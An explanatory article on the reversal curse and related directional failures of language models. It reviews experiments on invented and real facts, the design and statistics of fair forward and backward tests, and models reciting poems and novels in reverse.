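# Directional failures of language and multimodal models: converse relations, knowledge graphs, recited text and images

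## What it means for a model to know a fact in one direction

The reversal curse is a language model's failure to produce A when given B, even though it has learned "A is B". In the standard example, from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly answered "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" (Mary Lee Pfeiffer) but failed on "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?". Both questions concern the same fact, and a person who had just looked up the first answer would have no trouble with the second.

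That pair of questions comes from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which gave the failure its name. The pair is a good illustration but weak evidence. In a LessWrong post announcing the paper, the researchers noted that GPT-4 sometimes got the Cruise question right under other prompts. They expected more reliable failures for less famous people whose surname differs from their parent's, such as the actor Gabriel Macht. Stronger evidence comes from tests on invented facts, where the researchers control what the model has seen and in which order.

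A directional failure is any case in which a model succeeds in one direction of a relation and fails in the other, whatever the cause. The reversal curse is a directional failure involving a fact the model learned in training.

### Relations, triples and converses

A relation holds between things, as when one person is the child of another or a city is the capital of a country, whereas a property, such as being black, belongs to one thing. Nearly all the research on reversal concerns binary relations, which link exactly two things. Knowledge graphs are databases that store each fact of this kind as a triple with a head, a relation and a tail, for example (Paris, capital of, France).

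Every binary relation R has a converse, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) defines as the relation that x has to y whenever y has R to x. "Parent of" is the converse of "child of", and "below" is the converse of "above". Many machine-learning papers call this the "inverse". Stating the converse adds no information about the world. If Tom Cruise is the child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, then she is his parent. This is why it seems odd when a model can produce only one of the two statements.

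A relation is symmetric if it is its own converse. For example, if x is married to y, then y is married to x, and "sibling of" works the same way. Asymmetric relations, such as "taller than" and "parent of", never hold in both directions between the same two things. (Some machine-learning papers call these relations antisymmetric.) "Loves" is neither symmetric nor asymmetric, since love is sometimes returned and sometimes not.

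A fair test of the reverse direction depends on whether the relation is symmetric. If it is, a tester can swap the two names and keep the verb, but with an asymmetric relation a true statement becomes false unless the relation word changes too: "Alice is Bob's parent" becomes "Bob is Alice's child". Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, warn that "A is B" is misleading shorthand, because the facts need not contain the verb "is" and "B is A" need not follow from "A is B". In their formulation, the model is trained on a fact A R B, and the valid reverse question asks for A given B under the converse relation. A model that swapped the names around any relation would make a different mistake, which they call over-reversal.

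Everyday words fit this scheme only roughly. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns triples into plain sentences ("Name#1 is the father of Name#2") and treats "father" and "son" as an inverse pair. But a father may have a daughter, so the exact converse of "father of" is the clumsier "has as father".

Whether a query is forward or backward depends on the order of the two items in the training text, not on the relation itself. A query is forward if it names the first item and the model must supply the second, and backward if it names the second and the model must supply the first. The question "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" is therefore a forward query if the training text was "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", but a backward query if it was "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise".

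### Training, fine-tuning and prompts

Language models process text as tokens. A token is typically a word or a piece of a word, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts it, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call a model autoregressive if it generates text this way from left to right, adding each new token to the context before it predicts another. The probability of a whole text x₁, x₂, …, x_L is then a product:

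P(x₁ … x_L) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_L | x₁ … x_{L−1})

The vertical bar means "given". Training shows the model a great deal of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the network, to make the actual next token more probable. The first and largest round of training is called pretraining.

Training on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" raises the probability of "Mary" after "Tom Cruise's mother is", then of "Lee" after "Mary", and so on. The model never has to predict "Tom Cruise" from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". If A is Tom Cruise and B is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the sentence trains P(B | A), but answering who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is depends on P(A | B).

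Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on new material. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as the same next-token training used in pretraining, but on a much smaller and better dataset. Companies use it to make a model follow instructions. It is also useful for research on reversal, because researchers can invent facts and control how often, and in which order, each one appears in the training text. Nobody outside the company that trained a model knows this about the facts in its pretraining text.

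A prompt, the text a user gives the model, changes the context and the activity in the network but not the weights, as Jurafsky and Martin point out. So a model can have a fact available in two ways. The fact can be part of its stored knowledge, meaning that the model can produce it from its weights, or it can be in the prompt. "A is the father of B. Who is the son of A?" tests whether the model can use a fact in the prompt. If the model saw the first sentence in training, asking only the question tests its stored knowledge.

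Whether a model "knows" a fact it can give in only one direction depends partly on how knowing is defined. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it. A model *encodes* a fact if it can supply the missing item when shown the original passage up to that point. It *knows* the fact only if it answers four questions about it, two in each direction, correctly more than half the time. By these definitions, a model that can name the mother but not the son has encoded the fact but does not know it.

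### The experiments of 2023

In their first experiment, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent celebrities, each with a unique description. For instance, Daphne Barrington was the director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne was the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". They divided the facts into three sets of thirty. In one set the name always came before the description, and in another the description always came first. The third set showed each fact in both orders, in separate documents, and was included only to give the model a chance to learn that facts can be stated in either order. Each fact had thirty paraphrases in each order it appeared in, for a total of 3,600 short documents.

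The researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on this material and tested them on the first two sets with wordings that were not in the training data. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for the largest version, which has 175 billion weights. The last column comes from a separate test in which the prompt contained the statement.

| Order of the fact | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order | Reverse order, fact in the prompt |
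|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 | 100 |

Exact matching is a harsher test for a long description than for a name, so the 50.0 is less poor than it looks. The more telling comparison is between the two cases in which the model had to supply a name. It succeeded 96.7% of the time when the description had come first in training, but never when the name had come first. The failure therefore comes from the order of the training text, not from any general difficulty in producing names.

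A model that scores zero could still have partly learned a fact, if the correct name became more likely but not likely enough to be the model's answer. To check, Berglund and colleagues gave the models a description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the fine-tuning data. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no significant difference in any of the twelve runs. In eleven of them, the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. The runs share the same thirty facts, so this is weaker evidence than twelve independent results would be, but it shows no sign of partial learning.

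A later replication suggests that the probability goes instead to names that appeared at the end of training sentences. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same celebrity data and scored the correct name against three wrong ones. The model's accuracy was close to zero, compared with 25% for guessing, because it always gave higher probability to those names, whatever description came before them.

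Berglund and colleagues tried to eliminate the failure by varying the training settings, using another family of models (Meta's Llama-1) and enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents. With the larger dataset, a small GPT-3 model scored 99.9% on names in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. They also ran the test with instructions instead of celebrities. Models trained on "Answer <question> with <answer>" correctly answered over 80% of new questions of that kind, compared with less than 7% for models trained on "Answer with <answer> when you see <question>". Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li independently published the same finding a few days later for models they had trained from scratch, so fine-tuning is unlikely to be the cause.

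### The same fact in the prompt

The failure almost disappears when the model can read the fact in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues put a statement in the prompt in one order, along with three worked examples of the task, and asked for it in the other order. Every size of GPT-3 scored 100% on both sets, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% on one of them. The failure therefore cannot be explained by an inability to infer "B is A" from "A is B".

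The comparison slightly favors prompting, because the answer is in the prompt and, with only one new statement to look at, a model could do well by copying. Lampinen and colleagues made this much harder by placing the whole celebrity dataset in the prompt, so that the model had to pick the right person out of dozens. Gemini 1.5 Flash was still nearly perfect. Prompting also beat fine-tuning, though by a smaller margin, on invented comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", where the correct reversal is "glon are less dangerous than femp".

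In the LessWrong discussion, Owain Evans, the 2023 paper's senior author, distinguished reasoning from premises in the prompt from reasoning from premises learned in training. A model can seem human when it reasons from the prompt but not when it relies on what it learned in training. Jeon and colleagues conclude that a correct backward answer on a test is not evidence of stored knowledge if the prompt supplied the fact or examples of its converse.

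Lampinen and colleagues did find that fine-tuning alone produced reversals somewhat above chance on another of their datasets. It describes some 110 categories with their properties and relations, modelled on real animals and objects but with nonsense words throughout. They suggest that related facts help the model infer the reversal. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may infer "eagles are a type of bird" with help from "eagles have wings". The celebrity facts were isolated sentences about people who appear nowhere else, so the model had no related facts to use.

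### Real celebrities and newer models

The second experiment of Berglund and colleagues left invented facts behind. They took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It could name the parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 child–parent pairs. They then gave it each parent and asked for a child, ten times over, since a parent may have several children and the model might reasonably name a sibling. Counting a pair as a success if the celebrity turned up at least once, GPT-4 managed 33%. (The paper also gives a figure of 28%, as does the LessWrong post, presumably from a stricter count.)

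GPT-4's scores of 79% for naming a celebrity's parent and 33% for naming the child from the parent were measured on different sets. The second set, of 1,573 pairs, contains only parents GPT-4 had already named, so its score in the first direction on those pairs is 100% by construction, and the gap is wider than 79 against 33 suggests. "The Reversal Curse" treats the result as tentative because GPT-4's training data was unknown. Its explanation, that few texts mention the parent before the famous child, was a guess, and it was also possible that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be reticent about private individuals. Llama-1 models without such training showed the same gap, which makes reticence a poor explanation for most of it.

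Newer models show very different gaps between forward and backward recall, depending on how they learned the fact. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5 4B, a small model from Alibaba, on parent-to-child facts in one order only. It answered 99.0% of forward questions correctly and 3.0% of backward ones, much as GPT-3 might have. Calderon and colleagues tested large models on facts from Wikipedia, treating the order in the article as the forward direction and counting only facts that the model had encoded. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of them on forward questions and 74% on backward ones. Letting it reason at length before answering reduced the gap from about nine points to two.

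These results are compatible because a Wikipedia fact has probably also appeared elsewhere on the web in the opposite order. Berglund and colleagues had suggested that large and varied training sets might mask the curse in this way. A small gap on Wikipedia facts is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle a fact that appeared in its training data in only one order.

### The relations left untested

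The 2023 experiments covered names and descriptions, parents and children, and questions paired with answers. Berglund and colleagues listed three other kinds of relation for future work, and how general the curse is depends on whether it also occurs in relations like those three.

Logical implication came first on the list. The example pairs "X implies Y" with "Not X implies not Y", which is a slip, since the second does not follow from the first. The valid counterpart is "not Y implies not X". Spatial relations came next, with the question of whether a model that has learned "The cup is on the table" has also learned "The table is under the cup". Reversing this sentence means changing the preposition as well as the word order, just as reversing a statement about a parent means changing "parent" to "child".

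The last kind was relations among more than two things, as in "Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan are in the same group". These relations don't have a single reverse direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a non-symmetric relation between two things has one converse, but a relation between three things can have five and a relation between four can have 23. Being in the same group is symmetric, so all 24 orders of the four names state the same fact, but a training text may contain only one of them.

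## How to tell a directional failure from other errors

A model can get a backward question wrong for reasons unrelated to direction. It may never have learned the fact, or the tester may accept only one of several correct answers. When direction is the cause, the model can fail in distinct ways that need different tests.

### Four failures and a test for each

Suppose a model's training text included "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", one of the invented facts from 2023. The Daphne and Cora in the lower half of the table, who are relatives, need not appear in the training text.

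| Failure | Test question | What a failing model does |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot recall A from B | Who directed "A Journey Through Time"? | Gives some other name |
| It recognizes A among options but cannot produce it | The same question, asked openly and then with four names to choose from | Fails the open version and passes the other |
| It misreads which way a stated relation runs | Daphne is Cora's mother. Which of them is the child? | Answers "Daphne" |
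| It reverses a relation that should not be reversed | Daphne is Cora's mother. Is Cora Daphne's mother? | Answers "yes" |

The film questions test stored knowledge. The questions about Daphne and Cora supply the fact, so a wrong answer to one of them is an error in reading or logic. *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations* (2023) tests this kind of reading on 17 asymmetric relations.

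It is easy to confuse a failure of recall with a failure to understand the converse, because an ordinary backward question often changes two things at once: the order of the names and the relation word. A careful test varies them separately. If the training text said "A is the father of B", there are four possible questions:

| | Gives A, asks for B (forward) | Gives B, asks for A (backward) |
|---|---|---|
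| Same relation word | A is the father of whom? | Who is the father of B? |
| Converse word | Who is the son of A? | B is the son of whom? |

Zhu and colleagues ran this comparison on small models trained from scratch on invented families. With suitable training, the models correctly answered over 95% of questions like "Who is the son of A?", although the text had never called B a son. Their accuracy on backward questions was far lower with either word, so changing the order did much more harm than changing the word. *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (2024) uses a similar design, with questions such as "Who is A's father" and "B is whose father".

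### Open questions against multiple choice

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) make the fullest comparison of recall and recognition in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned six open chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights on the 2023 celebrity data, leaving out the people who appeared in both orders. They then asked about every person in both directions, first as an open question and then with four options taken from the same set of thirty.

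The table gives the range of scores across the six models. Guessing would score 25% on multiple choice. The open scores measure how many of the correct answer's words appear in the model's response.

| Order in training | Question | Open | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name given, description wanted | 91.5–97.4 | 65.3–74.7 |
| Name first | Description given, name wanted | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
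| Description first | Name given, description wanted | 4.9–11.1 | 24.2–28.2 |
| Description first | Description given, name wanted | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |

The reversal curse appears again in the scores on open-ended questions. The scores of 4.9–11.1 probably reflect common words that a wrong description shares with the right one. For people whose names came first, the curse disappears in multiple choice, where models that could almost never produce the name picked it about 70% of the time.

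The last row is strange because the models did no better than chance when the correct name was among the options, even though they could easily name the same people from their descriptions, in the trained order. For instance, Llama 2 13B correctly answered that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but when given four names including his, it chose Leona Hargrove. Two models with 70 billion weights showed the same pattern, so it isn't limited to small models.

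### A bias towards starting from names

Lin and colleagues attribute these results to what they call a thinking bias. When a model answers a question about a person, it starts from the names in the question or the options and tries to recall facts about each. If names came first in training, this works even when the question gives the description, because the model can check which of the four names leads to that description. If descriptions came first, starting from a name fails because it requires backward recall, yet the model mostly does this even when it could start from the description.

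To test this, they asked four of the fine-tuned models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The name was the subject of that fact in 70.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. When the original chat models, without fine-tuning, answered questions about real celebrities, the name was the subject in over 90% of cases. In one response, a model started from a name and attached the description to it, writing that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies" and then choosing Pendleton.

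A model's output may not reflect how it reaches its answer, so the researchers also looked inside two Llama 2 models. They estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the chosen letter by combining the attention weights (how much each token draws on the others) with the effect of small changes in those weights. In the middle and later layers, names had more influence than descriptions, whether the names appeared in the question or among the options.

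The bias is strong but not absolute. For description-first people, writing out a fact raised accuracy at picking the name to 42–48% in three of the four models, well above chance. Changes to training helped less. Extending training from 3 passes through the data to 20 left scores near chance, and adding practice multiple-choice questions about other invented people improved scores only for those people.

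An experiment by Lin and colleagues is good evidence that recall and recognition can fail separately. They retrained two Llama 2 models to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. The models' recall of names that had come first in training rose from about 1% to about 90%, but their multiple-choice accuracy on people whose descriptions had come first stayed between 24.5% and 33.2%.

The cause of the bias is less certain. Invented book titles and plots gave a similar result, with titles in the role of names, so the bias is not confined to people. It also persisted when names were as long as the descriptions, so the shortness of names does not explain it. Lin and colleagues suspect that it comes from the pretraining text. In a sample of English Wikipedia, 76.9% of the sentences containing a person's name had a name as their subject. This is consistent with their explanation, but they did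 not train a model on text with the opposite pattern, which would be needed to show that the pattern causes the bias.

### What recognition proves

Calderon and colleagues found a similar split in much larger models. On open questions about Wikipedia facts, 12 of their 13 models did worse on backward questions than on forward ones. When the models chose from four options, backward questions were easier than forward ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. They conclude that the models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one.

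This conclusion seems too strong. If a model can check each option by recalling forward from it, then it can pass a backward multiple-choice test with nothing stored in the backward direction. Lin and colleagues explain their own results this way. The explanation also fits the near-zero score that Lampinen and colleagues found when they compared the probabilities of four names without offering the model a choice. So when a model has seen a fact in only one order, it seems to need the options to recognize the answer. Wikipedia facts are a harder case because a model may well have seen them in both orders.

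### Other causes of a gap

Even a large difference between forward and backward scores can come from the choice of questions. The most common problem is a relation with one correct answer in the forward direction and many in the backward direction. For example, a person has one biological mother, but she may have five children. A person usually has one native language, while French has millions of native speakers. A tester who accepts only the recorded answer will mark other correct answers wrong, but only in the backward direction.

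Researchers handle questions with more than one correct answer in several ways. Jeon and colleagues accept either parent when both are valid. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, rank the model's predictions and, for a question with m correct answers, count how many of the top m are correct. The strictest approach is to drop such questions. Calderon and colleagues searched the web for other possible answers and discarded a fact if any of its questions was ambiguous, which helped cut 5,000 candidate facts to 2,150.

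Another way to score generously is to allow several attempts, as Berglund and colleagues did when they gave GPT-4 ten tries at naming a child. But this changes what the score means. A model with a 10% chance of giving the right name on each independent try has a 65% chance of giving it at least once in ten tries. Both directions therefore need the same number of tries.

Fame can also produce a gap between the two directions. He, He and colleagues (2025) isolated its effect in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* by using symmetric relations, such as sibling and spouse, which are worded the same in both directions. They tested OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and counted how often each name occurs in that data. They then asked the model to judge statements in both orders. It accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego.

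The model recognized more facts when the statement began with the frequent name and ended with the rare one, regardless of their order in the database. When both names occurred more than 100,000 times, the order made no statistically significant difference. A test of real facts can therefore show a gap between forward and backward questions just because the forward ones start from celebrities and the backward ones from their relatives. The celebrity–parent questions of 2023 have this form.

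Rare facts are also harder to recall in either direction. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the popular pages and 94.5% of those from the little-visited ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it could recall 84.6% from the popular pages but only 63.3% from the little-visited ones. This 21-point gap is more than twice the nine-point gap between forward and backward questions in GPT-5.

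Some confounds can also hide a directional failure. This happens when the training data contains a fact in both orders. When Zhu and colleagues deliberately included both "chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef" in the training data, the gap between directions nearly disappeared. To rule this out for real facts, researchers would have to search the training data for facts that occur in only one order, as Berglund and colleagues proposed.

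Finally, the two directions may differ in how easy they are to guess. In the data of Zhu and colleagues, a person's job is one of 300 occupations and a name is one of a million combinations, so a random guess would be right once in 300 tries for the job and almost never for the name. Even the number of possible answers can be misleading, because some guesses are better than others. Berglund and colleagues attribute the scores of up to 7% in their reversed-instruction test to chance, because their models gave answers from training that suited the question's topic and some happened to be right.

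### A worked example

Suppose a tester asks a model about each of 200 facts in both directions. The model answers 160 correctly forward and 40 correctly backward, including 36 that it answers correctly both ways.

| | Backward right | Backward wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward right | 36 | 124 | 160 |
| Forward wrong | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The model answered 80% of the questions correctly in the forward direction and 20% in the backward direction. But the 20% is calculated over all the facts, including some the model may never have learned, and failing to reverse those is not evidence of a reversal curse. Of the 160 facts it knew forward, it answered 36 backward, or 22.5%, which is a better measure of reversal. As with GPT-4 and the celebrities' parents, the forward rate to compare this with is 100%, not 80%, because it covers only facts the model knew forward.

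Choosing the facts by forward success leaves out the four facts that the model answered only backward. Calderon and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only encoded facts, but their test of encoding also requires the model to supply the item that came second in the article, so it favors the forward direction too.

To judge whether the gap could be an accident, He and colleagues use McNemar's test, which looks only at facts that the model got right in one direction and wrong in the other. Here there are 124 of one kind and 4 of the other:

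(124 − 4)² / (124 + 4) = 112.5

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so luck in the choice of facts cannot plausibly explain the gap. The test cannot rule out fame, multiple answers or easier guessing as the cause.

The next step is a chance baseline. If the model knows a share k of the facts backward and guesses the others with a success rate of c, its expected score is k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives (score − c) / (1 − c). What a score of 22.5% means then depends heavily on the format:

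| If the model guesses among | Expected from guessing alone, out of 160 | Share known backward, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 names | 5 | 20% |
| 10 names | 16 | 14% |
| 4 listed options | 40 | none |

The 2023 celebrity data is like the top row, because a model picking at random from the thirty names in one group would be right 3.3% of the time. In a four-option test, the same 36 correct answers would be no better than guessing.

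The facts that the model missed forward provide a check on the baseline. It got 4 of those 40 (10%) right backward. If it had seen every fact in only one order, most of these were probably lucky guesses, and 10% would be a more realistic baseline than one in thirty. With so few facts, however, the difference between 10% and 22.5% falls just short of statistical significance. This imaginary test would be convincing evidence of a gap between the directions, but only weak evidence that knowing a fact forward helps the model answer backward.

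### When "B is A" does not follow from "A is B"

All of this assumes that the backward question has a correct answer that follows from the original fact. Berglund and colleagues justify the assumption for their data on the grounds that identity is symmetric, so if A is the same thing as B, then B is the same thing as A. The assumption holds for Daphne Barrington because "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" describes exactly one person. But "is" often ascribes a property instead, as in "Leopards are fast", from which it does not follow that fast things are leopards.

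If a tester only swaps the two names in an asymmetric relation, the test scores models backwards. A model that has learned "Daphne is Cora's mother" and correctly rejects "Cora is Daphne's mother" appears to have the reversal curse, while one that accepts the swapped sentence, an error called over-reversal, appears not to have it. To avoid this, Jeon and colleagues pair each fact with its converse. For "The capital of France is Paris", the reverse question is "Which country has Paris as its capital?"

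Over-reversal can look like success even in a well-designed experiment. In 2020, Kassner and colleagues trained BERT, a model that fills in hidden words, on invented facts about 500 relations, half of them symmetric. They held back the reversals of some symmetric facts from training, and BERT scored 98.4% on these, as if it had learned which relations are symmetric. But it also reversed nearly all the facts they tested from the other relations. They point out that the training data put BERT at a disadvantage, because nothing in it indicated that any relation was not symmetric.

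A test of reversal should therefore include relations that do not reverse. *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs* (2023) gives credit on an asymmetric relation only if the model accepts the true statement and rejects the swapped one, so a model that agrees with everything scores zero. *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2025) mixes relations that reverse with relations that do not in one test. The model receives a statement, such as that Nibong LRT Station is part of LRT Singapore, and must label it as supporting or contradicting the same statement with the names swapped. Swapping the names makes this statement false, whereas a statement that one country borders another stays true.

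## Reciting poems, texts and lists forwards and backwards

Memorized text tests direction more cleanly than facts do, because the model does not have to work out a converse relation, such as the one between "mother" and "child". The tester quotes a line of a poem and asks for the next line or the previous one.

Recitation also avoids several of the confounds that affect facts. Apart from refrains, each line has one successor and one predecessor, so neither direction has extra correct answers. Both answers are lines of similar length, which makes them about equally hard to guess. And nearly every copy of a poem prints the lines in the same order, whereas the web may state a fact about a celebrity both ways round. (An essay that quotes the end of a poem before its beginning is an exception.)

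A model's failure to recite a text backwards is evidence of a directional problem only if the model can recite it forwards. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tried Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and some less common Chinese poems on ChatGPT, which did so badly forwards that they saw little point in testing it backwards. Newer models need the same check. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *GhazalBench*, gave models the first verse of a couplet by Hafez or Saadi, two classical Persian poets, and asked for the second verse. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced it, exactly or nearly, for 44.5% of 438 couplets by Hafez but only 2.6% of 498 by Saadi, so a failure to recite Saadi backwards would not be evidence of a directional problem.

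### Why a good forward model cannot search backwards

Suppose a model has memorized this poem:

1. The kettle sings at dawn.
2. A grey cat finds the chair.
3. Snow settles on the wall.

The model gives line 2 a high probability after line 1, and line 3 a high probability after line 2. A user then quotes line 3 and asks for the line before it.

In principle, the forward probabilities are enough to work out the answer. There are two ways to calculate the probability that some text s appears with line 3 right after it. One starts from s and the other from line 3, and they must agree:

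P(s) × P(line 3 | s) = P(line 3) × P(s came before | line 3)

Dividing both sides by P(line 3) gives Bayes' rule:

P(s came before | line 3) = P(line 3 | s) × P(s) / P(line 3)

An autoregressive model can calculate P(s) and P(line 3 | s) for any s, since both are ordinary left-to-right probabilities. P(line 3) is the same for every candidate, so it makes no difference to which one wins. With invented but plausible numbers, the comparison looks like this:

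| Candidate s | P(s) | P(line 3 given s) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grey cat finds the chair. | 10⁻⁹ | 0.9 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The kettle sings at dawn. | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 10⁻¹² |
| It was a cold night. | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁴ |

The correct line scores 900 times as high as the poem's first line. The everyday sentence is a thousand times more common than either of them, but line 3 almost never follows it.

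However, someone has to supply the candidate lines. *RECALL* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a vocabulary of v tokens allows vᵏ possible lines of k tokens. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and each of the six words in line 2 is one token, there are 10³⁰ candidates. Checking a billion per second would take about 30 trillion years.

A model instead generates its answer one token at a time. Training on the poem made "A grey cat" more probable after "dawn", but not after a question that quotes the words about the snow on the wall.

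This argument rules out an exhaustive search, but it does not prove that training leaves no other kind of backward link. Only experiments can settle that. The argument is consistent with the better results on multiple-choice questions, where the options serve as a short list of candidates.

### Poems and novels in both directions

In the simplest experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the next and previous lines in 20 poems (*Anchor Function*). Allen-Zhu and Li used pairs of consecutive sentences from Jane Austen's six novels, keeping only pairs in which both sentences had between 50 and 300 characters. This excluded short sentences like "What is his name?" and left 2,873 pairs from *Pride and Prejudice*. They then named the book, quoted one sentence and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the sentence before or after it.

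*Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) tests three models on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems, without fine-tuning them on the pairs. GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B are autoregressive. LLaDA 8B is a masked diffusion language model, which learns to restore hidden tokens anywhere in a text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in all three experiments.

| Text | Model | Next line or sentence | Previous line or sentence |
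|---|---|---|---|
| 20 poems | GPT-4 | 95 | 5 |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | GPT-4 | 65.9 | 0.8 |
| 496 Chinese line pairs | GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 |
| 496 Chinese line pairs | Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9 | 38.0 |
| 496 Chinese line pairs | LLaDA 8B | 48.8 | 42.4 |

The 20-poem test is too small to measure the gap precisely. If each poem supplied one question, GPT-4 got 19 right forwards and 1 backwards, which is compatible with a true backward accuracy of nearly 25%. The Austen result is much firmer, because GPT-4 could continue about 1,900 of the sentences from *Pride and Prejudice* but could give the preceding sentence for only about 23.

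Ignorance of the text can hardly explain a gap this large, since GPT-4 could recite most of it. But the experiment cannot show exactly what GPT-4 saw in training, and Allen-Zhu and Li treat it as an illustration. Their main evidence comes from models they trained from scratch on invented biographies. When the biographies began with the person's name, the models could almost never give the name, even if the question listed all the other details.

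The autoregressive models did much better backwards on the Chinese poems than GPT-4 had done on Austen. This may be because people quote and discuss famous couplets far more than ordinary sentences from a novel, so the web has more text in which the second line comes before the first. School exercises that ask for the missing half of a couplet would have the same effect.

The errors can be elaborate. When asked for the line before "但闻人语响" ("only the sound of voices is heard"), from a poem by Wang Wei, LLaDA correctly gave "空山不见人" ("on the empty mountain, no one is seen"). GPT-4o gave a line about falling blossoms from a different poem, credited both lines to Li Qingzhao, and explained the feelings they expressed.

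*Large Language Diffusion Models* concludes that LLaDA overcomes the reversal curse and beats GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 backwards by a large margin. The first claim is better supported than the second. The gap between LLaDA's forward and backward scores is only 6.4 points, compared with 48.4 for GPT-4o and 37.9 for Qwen2.5, though mainly because LLaDA was so much weaker forwards. In the backward direction, LLaDA leads Qwen2.5 by 4.4 points. With 496 pairs, a difference of about 6 points would be needed to rule out chance, if the two scores are treated as separate samples.

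LLaDA's weaker forward recitation may not come from its design. It was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the amount of training. A fairer comparison would count only the lines each model can recite forwards and measure the share it can also recite backwards. The published scores give only an upper limit on that share, which is 41% for GPT-4o, 50% for Qwen2.5 and 87% for LLaDA. If LLaDA's true share is near 87%, it has little trouble reversing the lines it knows.

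Allen-Zhu and Li also tested shorter sequences, using 2,244 common four-character Chinese idioms. They hid one character and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to fill it in. Filling in the first character was the backward case, because the model had to infer it from the three that follow. They also hid one line from each of 233 well-known pairs of poem lines. The models had great difficulty in the backward direction on these tasks too, so the failure is not limited to long passages of prose.

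### Getting back to an earlier line

GPT-4 could give the preceding verse of the Bible, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that it often did so using the verse numbers. Given a verse, it wrote down the number, such as 9:5, subtracted one, and recited verse 9:4. Bibles and websites print the number sometimes before a verse and sometimes after it, so a model can learn to recall the number from the verse and the verse from the number. Apart from the subtraction, each step is forward recall. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to important documents so that models can retrieve earlier lines in the same way.

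Most poems have no verse numbers, but they have titles and refrains. Nwadike and colleagues propose that any repeated phrase can take a model back to an earlier part of a text, and they call a token or phrase that does this a "cycle token". Suppose the three-line poem is titled "Winter Morning", and a web page prints the title above and below the poem. After line 3, the model can predict the title, then line 1, then line 2, so it reaches the line before line 3 by predicting only forwards.

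To test the idea, they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 100 sequences of four numbers, such as 79, 155, 264, 79. They then checked whether the model could start from 264, go on to 79, and from there reach 155, which came before 264 in the sequence. It learned to do this perfectly.

The method also worked with other numbers in between, although with up to 64 of them the network needed larger internal representations to learn it quickly. It also worked when the repeated number linked two separate training sequences, but failed when the training data contained a competing continuation. For example, if one sequence was 79, 155, 264 and another was 264, 79 and then, say, 310, a model that had just produced 264 and 79 continued with 310 rather than 155. What followed the pair "264, 79" in training outweighed what usually followed 79 alone.

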